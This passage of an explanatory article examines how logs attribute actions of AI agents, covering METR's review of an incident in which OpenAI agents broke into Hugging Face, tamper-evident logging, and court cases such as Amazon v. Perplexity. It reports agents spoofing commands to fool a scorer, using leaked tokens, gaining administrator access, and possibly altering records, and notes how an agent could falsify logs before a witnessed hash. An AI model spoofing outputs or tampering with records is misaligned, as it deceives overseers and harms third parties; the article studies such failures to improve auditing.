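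OpenAI also attested that it hadn't redacted the transcripts. METR saw no sign of redaction but couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, though METR states that it disclosed every removal that mattered to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. METR acknowledges that it made some editing decisions partly because it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators.

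The investigators read only a small part of the transcripts themselves because many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did most of the reading. METR noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and couldn't rule out that it had lied.

The agents had also falsified some of the evidence. They expected an automated scorer to check how they had solved their tasks, so they developed a way to show one command in the transcript while running another. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output is "SPOOFTEST". METR found such tests in 96 transcripts, about 7%. The tests were small and obvious, and METR found no case of an agent hiding a real action this way, but a thorough forgery would be harder to find.

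OpenAI reports that it saw attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. This seems to contradict METR. Both may be right if OpenAI means that nobody altered the log after the event, because a log can accurately record a false output. This distinction matters little for premise 1, since the entry is false in either case.

An operator's record is most convincing when someone with different interests has a matching record. Hugging Face reported cutting off the agents on 13 July, and the transcripts show them losing access then. The security firm HiddenLayer independently catalogued 547 objects from two public repositories that the agents used to pass files, including their tools and stolen data. If OpenAI had left an episode out of its account, either record could have revealed the omission.

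In late July, just before agreeing the terms of its work with OpenAI, METR called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with broad access that included running the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At OpenAI, METR couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had locked it away. That was a sensible safety measure, but it made the operator's stored records more important.

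### An architecture for auditing agents

Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that the user's software, the agent and the service each record their own part of an interaction. Their draft for the IETF defines four types of record. Suppose Ana's agent deletes a bucket at an outside storage firm:

| Record | What it covers | In Ana's case |
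|---|---|---|
| Interaction | prompts, replies, approvals and refusals | Ana asks for the cleanup |
| Delegation | authority that one party gives another | the agent lets a sub-agent delete buckets until 14:30 |
| Authorization transition | changes in permission over time | Ana extends the agent's access from reading to deleting |
| Action | the request where it takes effect | the storage service deletes billing/reports |

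A shared identifier connects the records, and each one can also point to the event that led to it. Adapted from the draft's example, the action record might contain:

```json
{
  "event_id": "act-456",
  "trace_id": "trace-abc",
  "parent_id": "int-001",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "cleanup-agent" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "ana@example.com" },
  "action": { "target": "storage-service", "operation": "delete_bucket" }
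}
```

An investigator at the storage firm could ask Ana's company for "int-001" and read the request that led to the deletion. The firm's own log would never contain this evidence about premise 4. The service must record the request as it arrived rather than as the agent described it, so a false transcript would conflict with the service's record.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz also separate the auditing service, which signs and stores the records, from the agent, because an agent's own records can't settle a dispute with a third party. The July transcripts support this separation, because they show the agents tampering with the system that ran their commands. One program may still both run an agent and record its actions, but the draft then calls for outside registration of the records as a safeguard.

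The draft lists three problems it doesn't solve: a service that refuses to record what happened, collusion by an operator who controls every role, and the model's conduct. The July attack would raise a fourth, because agents that break in with leaked tokens have no reason to send the victim a truthful identifier for their run. Hugging Face's log would therefore have contained no link to the run. The architecture would have helped mostly inside OpenAI, where separate records from Artifactory and the network could have corroborated the transcripts.

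The version of 18 May was an individual proposal, valid until 19 November. The IETF took up the subject in November at its San Francisco meeting, in a "birds of a feather" session called AUDIT. The IETF uses such sessions to find out whether there is enough support to start a working group. The agenda ruled out presentations of draft solutions, set aside a third of the 90 minutes for open discussion of the scope and charter, and listed three uses: consumers' agents, companies setting up cloud systems, and the auditing of audio and text. A working group would still have to write the standards, which the draft divides into 11 pieces of work.

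### Tamper-evident logs and outside witnesses

The architecture's answer to a dishonest or compromised record keeper is a transparency log, which accepts new records from approved parties and from which nobody can remove one unnoticed. Such logs rely on hash functions. In the simplest form, each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

```
h(i) = H( h(i-1) || r(i) )
```

Here r(i) is record number i, H is the hash function, and || joins two texts. If somebody alters record 500, h(500) and every later hash change. An operator could then recalculate those hashes, as with Oswal and Cadeddu's ledger. But if an outside witness had received, say, h(1000) on 13 July, the new value wouldn't match the witness's copy.

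Checking one record this way means recalculating the chain from that record to the witnessed hash. Large logs usually arrange the hashes in a tree instead, combining them in pairs until a single value, the root, covers every record. To prove that a record is in the log, the operator supplies one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree. A log with 1.2 million entries, the number METR received from the message board, requires 21 hashes.

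An operator could still keep two versions of the log and show one to a regulator and the other to an injured company. Witnesses can expose this by comparing the roots they have received. Kuehlewind and Birkholz advise anyone worried about a corrupt transparency service to register records with several services and check that they agree. Prompts can stay private because the log needs only a hash of each one, but registering a record reveals that something happened at that time.

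OpenAI collected the message-board data on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the systems it ran on. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed old messages but couldn't rule it out. If OpenAI had sent a root hash of the board to an outside witness every hour, METR could have checked the entries from 8 to 13 July against it. A similar log of transcripts would have shown how many transcripts existed, so METR could have asked for all of them or a random sample without depending on OpenAI's searches.

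The "SPOOFTEST" output would have passed every such check, because it was false before anyone recorded it. An agent that controls the recorder can also falsify records until the next root is published, which gives it up to an hour on an hourly schedule. A witness can vouch only for records that exist, so if an operator never records a run, the affected company's log may be the only evidence of it.

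## Account holder and responsible party: what a log entry proves in law

Suppose the billing reports belonged to a client of Ana's company, and the client sues over the deletion. Its lawyers have one entry from the storage service, showing that ana@example.com deleted billing/reports at 14:02:11. Even if every hash matches and nobody has altered the log, the court must still decide whether the client may use the entry as evidence, whether the entry, together with any other evidence, shows that Ana deleted the bucket, and who has to compensate the client.

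The answers can point to different parties. A judge could admit the entry, find that the cleanup agent sent the request, and order Ana's employer to pay, because employers are generally liable for harm that employees cause in the course of their work. The log would correctly identify the account holder but not the actor or the responsible party.

### Premise 1: admitting the record

In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the client to produce only enough evidence for a jury to find that the entry is what the client claims it is. For computer output, the client can do this by describing the system and showing that it produces accurate results. Since December 2017, Rule 902(13) has allowed a qualified person to certify this in writing, so the client may not need to bring an engineer from the storage service to court. Rule 902(14) also allows written certification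 for copies of electronic data, which an expert usually checks by comparing hashes.

The client also has to deal with the hearsay rule, which generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove that their content is true. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a map marker and coordinates generated by Google Earth were not hearsay, because a program, not a person, had made the assertion. That reasoning fits an entry that a storage service writes automatically, but not a session name or commit message that an employee types. However, a party's own statements are usually admissible against that party.

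According to the notes to Rule 902(13), a certificate establishes only that the output came from the system. In the notes' example, a defendant faced with a certified printout of a defamatory web page can still argue that somebody else put the statement there. Ana could likewise accept the certificate for the storage log and still deny that she deleted anything.

An investigator who relies on activity patterns may face a higher bar. In August 2025, the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 for comment. The draft would apply the reliability standard for expert testimony to machine-generated output offered without an expert witness, if a person giving the same opinion would have to meet that standard. The rule would probably cover a detector's conclusion that software was operating Ana's browser, but not a deletion entry. The detector's error rates on people like Ana would then affect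 whether a jury could hear that conclusion.

### Remote access to branch accounts

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office scandal showed how this can harm the person named in the records. Subpostmasters, who run local post office branches, kept their accounts on Fujitsu's Horizon system. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office held them liable. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that courts wrongly convicted hundreds of them over shortfalls caused by errors in Horizon.

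About 550 subpostmasters sued. In the December 2019 *Horizon Issues* judgment in *Bates v Post Office*, Mr Justice Fraser found that Horizon contained bugs capable of causing shortfalls, which defeats premise 1. He also found that Fujitsu staff could remotely insert, change and delete transactions in branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent, which the Post Office had long denied. In the older version of Horizon, an inserted transaction could look as if somebody had entered it in the branch.

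That finding also defeats premise 3, even for a system without bugs. A branch account could contain an accurate entry for a transaction that the subpostmaster never made, and nothing on the screen would distinguish it from the others. An entry that an agent makes under Ana's credential has the same defect. Ana is in a much better position than the subpostmasters because she set up the agent and can say so, whereas they had to discover that remote access existed.

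The Post Office at first resisted disclosing Fujitsu's log of known errors, and subpostmasters had no other way to learn which faults might explain a shortfall. The presumption that the computer was working correctly makes this worse, because the person with the least access to the system must find the first sign that it failed.

The presumption took its present form when Parliament repealed section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, with effect from 2000. Section 69 had required prosecutors to show that a computer was operating properly before they could rely on its records. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered this unworkable. The Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025, but that did not itself change the rule.

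Parliament dealt with the convictions separately. Legislation in May 2024 aimed to overturn about 900 that had rested on Horizon evidence, according to Flinders in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*. It left out people convicted over Capture, an earlier Post Office program. One of them, Patricia Owen, pleaded not guilty to stealing £6,000 and received a suspended sentence in 1998. Forensic investigators concluded in 2024 that there was a "reasonable likelihood" that Capture had caused shortfalls. Her family was still waiting for a decision on her appeal when Flinders wrote.

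The court convicted Owen while section 69 was still in force, which weakens the case for simply bringing it back. A certificate that the computer was working would help a defendant little if neither side knew about the fault. Early access to error reports and to records of who could write to the account would probably help more. For an agent, the equivalent would be the operator's run record and a list of every program that held the credential.

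### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires some AI systems to keep logs, but mostly doesn't require those logs to record who acted. Under Article 12, high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess people's credit, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor how the system works. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, twice as long as AWS keeps event history by default.

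The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Even these logs need not identify the person who started the search or the account it ran under.

An agent that deletes unused storage would probably not count as high-risk. If it did, the duty would apply to the agent's own log, and the storage service could still record only ana@example.com. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

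### Premises 2 and 3: whose act it was

A court can admit a log entry and still find that it shows too little about the person. *United States v. Vayner* (2014) concerned a printout of a social media profile with the defendant's name and photograph. The appeals court in New York held that the trial judge should not have admitted it as the defendant's own page, because the prosecution had not shown that he created or controlled it.

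The evidence in *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018) was closer to an audit log entry. A film company traced illegal copying to an internet connection and sued the subscriber, who ran an adult foster care home where others could use it. The Ninth Circuit held that being the subscriber was not enough, by itself, to make a plausible claim that he had done the copying. Premise 2 was false for that connection, much as it is for a service account that several programs share. A password-protected account is stronger evidence than an internet connection, so Ana couldn't expect the client's case to fail this early. She would need evidence that something else used her credential.

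Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that covers contracts and other electronic dealings. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". A party can show this in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure works. A successful login is therefore evidence of who acted, which a court weighs with the other evidence.

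According to the drafters' comments on section 9 of UETA, however, a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agent, which the drafters describe as a tool. In their example, a company's computer sends a purchase order when stock runs low, and the order is the company's act even though nobody in the company saw it. So if an agent made a purchase under Ana's credential, the order could be attributable to her or her employer even if premise 3 were factually false.

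It is doubtful that this covers the deletion. UETA applies to records and signatures in transactions between parties who have agreed to deal electronically. An order for more storage clearly qualifies. A request to delete a bucket might qualify if the storage contract lets the customer give instructions that way. But the client's claim is about damage, which depends mainly on negligence law and the contract between the two companies.

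### Amazon v. Perplexity: the agent in a customer's session

The litigation closest to Ana's logged-in session concerns shopping. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet that runs on the user's computer and has an optional agent, the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, it works in a loop:

1. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page in the user's browser.
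2. It sends the screenshot to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers return instructions on what to do next.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the browser, and Amazon's server answers the browser.

PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports Perplexity's claim, in its appeal brief, that the Assistant can't log in to an Amazon account by itself and needs the user's further approval to buy anything. Amazon's expert conceded that no Perplexity server sent requests directly to Amazon, so everything reached Amazon in the customer's own session.

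Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, for example in the user-agent line. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports Amazon's allegation that the Assistant didn't do so and that Amazon couldn't distinguish its activity from a person's. Amazon (2025) called this intentional evasion in a letter to Perplexity dated 31 October 2025. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the line after Amazon blocked the Assistant.

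Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence of a violation and granted a preliminary injunction, which applies until trial. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. Her order barred Perplexity from using agents on Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal.

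On appeal, Amazon argued that the Assistant's conduct, including each click, belongs to Perplexity because the Assistant works autonomously on instructions from Perplexity's servers. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout, and argued that any intent behind the software's actions was the user's.

In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026), writing for three judges on 4 August, vacated the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and Perplexity's Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Access means entering a computer system. On the evidence before the court, the user entered Amazon's system with the Assistant's help, while Perplexity received screenshots and sent back instructions. The claim under Californian law failed for the same reason.

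Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. He reasoned that if Perplexity were breaking into Amazon, customers who used the Assistant might be criminally liable for helping.

According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, no federal appeals court had previously addressed whether agents acting for users may access online platforms. The court concluded that the customer "accessed" the site, which a careless reader would also conclude from Amazon's log because the customer's account made the request. But the court reached this conclusion by interpreting one word in a criminal statute. It didn't find that the customer chose each click, so the case doesn't support premise 4.

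Smith says the ruling concerned only whether Amazon was likely to win. It left open whether Perplexity could, on other facts, have enough control over the Assistant to gain entry itself, and whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. Smith also says that little or no case law addresses responsibility for such agents. The decision would give an injured client of Ana's company almost no help.

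McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, slightly overstates how far the ruling agrees with his harsh criticism of Judge Chesney's order. Smith faulted her analysis of access but acknowledged that *Power Ventures* had implied that a company working through its users' accounts accessed Facebook's servers. He distinguished that case partly because its judges had assumed access without discussing it.

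Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left it in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law in an amended complaint filed on 21 September (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Smith had noted that his ruling didn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service.

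Amazon had begun blocking Meta's assistant Muse the day before. A notice said that continued access by an unauthorized agent violated conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to. Under this approach, it matters less who clicked. A customer who promised not to let agents in breaches the contract by sending one, and the log entry under the customer's name identifies the right party to the contract. It is harder to hold the agent's maker liable this way unless the maker has made a promise of its own.

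At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, the judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August decision rested on a browser that runs on the user's computer and on servers that never contacted Amazon's. If the phone version works differently, the same test of access could give another answer. The surviving claims have passed only the first check, and no court has yet decided after a trial who acted.

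### Premise 4: a tool or an agent in law

Ana asked for unused storage to be removed, and the agent wrongly judged a bucket to be unused. Lawyers have two established ways to connect such an act to a person.

One approach is to treat the software as a tool. The UETA drafters reasoned that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for its results, because a tool has no will of its own. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, is a simple example of this approach. A chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds. The tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages. The decision binds no other court, but its reasoning would be hard to rebut if Ana's company tried to blame the cleanup agent.

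The other is agency law, which governs people who act for others. In this field, "principal" means the person represented, not the identity a computer assigns to a caller. A human agent's acts bind the principal if they fall within the agent's actual authority, which depends on how the agent reasonably understood the principal's instructions. Under apparent authority, they also bind the principal if something the principal did led an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent was authorized. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law from 2006, a computer program isn't an agent, because an agent must be a person. A court could still apply the rules by analogy.

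Applied to the bucket, the two approaches would probably work out like this:

| What happened | The software as Ana's tool | Agency rules by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Ana named the billing bucket | her act | her act, within actual authority |
| the agent misjudged which storage was unused | attributable to her side in a contract; for damage, the client must usually show carelessness | depends on whether its reading of her instruction was reasonable |
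| hidden text in a document told it to delete the bucket | unclear, since an outsider was directing the tool | outside actual authority, though apparent authority might bind her side |
| a thief used the agent's key | not her act, though careless storage of the key might make her side liable | not her act, since the thief doesn't represent her |

The tool theory is simpler and the statutes support it, but it fits the third row worst because an ordinary tool can't take instructions from a stranger. The agency rules handle that case better because they depend on what Ana authorized, which is the legal form of premise 4. But they also depend on what the agent reasonably believed, and a court would struggle to find a belief in a language model's output. Courts have not settled which approach should govern an agent misled by hidden instructions.

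Carelessness will often matter more than either theory. The client could argue that Ana gave the agent permission to delete every team's buckets, left for lunch and never required a confirmation. Courts know how to judge such conduct, and it would support a claim against her employer even if she never decided on this deletion. A criminal prosecution would usually need more, because a statute such as the CFAA requires intent, and a log entry is poor evidence of intent when an agent's mistake explains it equally well.

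Agency law also includes ratification, by which a person who learns of an unauthorized act and accepts it becomes responsible as if they had authorized it. If Ana found out about the deletion that afternoon and reported the saved storage costs as an achievement, the client would cite the report as evidence that she had ratified it. A sign-off line on a Linux commit is similar evidence that the signer accepted the code.

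### Contracts that nobody read

For contracts, legislators have partly dropped premise 4. Under section 14 of UETA, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. Section 10 gives some relief for mistakes, but its rule for individuals covers errors a person makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave no chance to correct them. As written, it wouldn't help Ana if her own agent ordered a thousand times too much storage.

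The drafters considered software like Ana's agent. In their comments, they assume that an electronic agent works within its preset programming, but they foresee programs that learn from experience and devise new instructions, and leave courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed the question again in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* of 2024. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. Without such an agreement, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Under article 8, the other party can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. For example, a storage firm would have trouble relying on an order for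 a thousand times the usual amount, but not on a plausible order.

Article 8 restores a version of premise 4, but only when the other side had reason to doubt it. That seems a sensible compromise, because a seller can notice an absurd order but has no way to check what Ana told her agent. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. This one also covers contracts, so it wouldn't decide the client's claim for lost reports.

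In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose state of mind counted when two trading programs exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. One side argued that the other had known of the mistake. The court looked at what the programmer knew from the time of writing the program up to the trades. This worked because the program was deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. Nobody at Ana's company or the agent's developer wrote a rule that billing reports count as unused, and the court's method would find no one who had thought of them that way.

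### Payments after a customer hands over access

Banks faced the problem of borrowed credentials long before AI agents, and legislators gave them different rules in different places.

In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a consumer's losses from unauthorized transfers, often to $50 if the consumer promptly reports a lost card or code. The limit doesn't cover transfers by someone the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access to, until the consumer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorized. Under the official commentary to Regulation E, which implements the Act, this is true even if the person exceeds the authority given. Someone who lends a cousin a bank card to withdraw $100 therefore bears the loss if the cousin takes $1,000. The limit does apply if a thief got the card or code by robbery or fraud.

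If Ana gives an agent her bank login to pay one bill and it pays the wrong company, she probably bears the loss. Either the agent is her tool and she made the transfer herself, or its operator counts as the person who made it and she furnished the means of access. The case is much harder if a criminal's hidden instructions caused the payment, because Ana furnished access to the agent and a stranger then used it by deceiving the software. Neither the Act nor the commentary was written with such a case in mind, and the answer may depend on whether a court treats it as excess of authority or as fraud.

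The Act does require the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorized. Business accounts have less protection. Under article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted, a bank can often treat a payment order as the customer's even if the customer did not authorize it, provided the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. The customer can avoid liability by proving that the order did not come from anyone it had entrusted with such tasks or anyone who got in through its own systems. A company whose agent holds the payment key would find that hard to prove.

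The EU's second Payment Services Directive of 2015 takes nearly the opposite approach to the record. If a customer denies having authorized a payment, the bank must show that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately. Under article 72, the recorded use of the customer's card or login is "in itself not necessarily" enough to prove that the customer authorized the payment. The directive therefore rejects the step from a log entry to premise 4. Customers still bear the whole loss if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, so a bank could argue that giving an agent the login was grossly negligent.

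### Should the account holder answer for everything?

There is a strong case for holding Ana's side responsible for whatever happens under her credential. She or her employer chose the agent, set its permissions and could have required a confirmation. The storage service could do none of this and saw only a valid credential. If "my agent did it" were a defence, people would have a reason to use agents for anything they might later regret, and some would make the claim falsely, since many agents' markers are easy to forge. A firm rule is also easier to apply, because nobody has to reconstruct a conversation that the company may have deleted.

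On questions of fact, the stronger view is that a log entry is only evidence, which anybody may rebut. The users whose leaked tokens OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face had not chosen those agents or given them permission, yet a strict rule that didn't allow rebuttal would hold those users responsible for the attack. Subpostmasters were wrongly convicted after the Post Office treated its own records as conclusive. Account holders may also lack access to the evidence that would clear them. In the Medicare portal case, even the affected agency learned of the agent only months later.

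Separating who acted from who pays resolves much of the disagreement. A contract or a payment statute can make Ana's company bear a loss without any finding that she took the action. Such a rule is reasonable where the account holder knowingly gave an agent access, but much less so where somebody stole the credential. The company's liability under the rule is no reason to discipline Ana for a decision she didn't make, and it can't establish the intent that a criminal charge requires.

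In the client's lawsuit, then, the entry should count as evidence against Ana's side that calls for an answer. Her company can give one because it holds the prompt, the run record and the list of programs with access. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a party should have preserved electronic records for a lawsuit but lost them by failing to take reasonable steps, the court can order measures to cure the harm to the other side. If the court finds that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the records, the court can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to that party. If the software deletes an agent's transcript after 30 days, it could easily be gone before the company's lawyers learn it existed.
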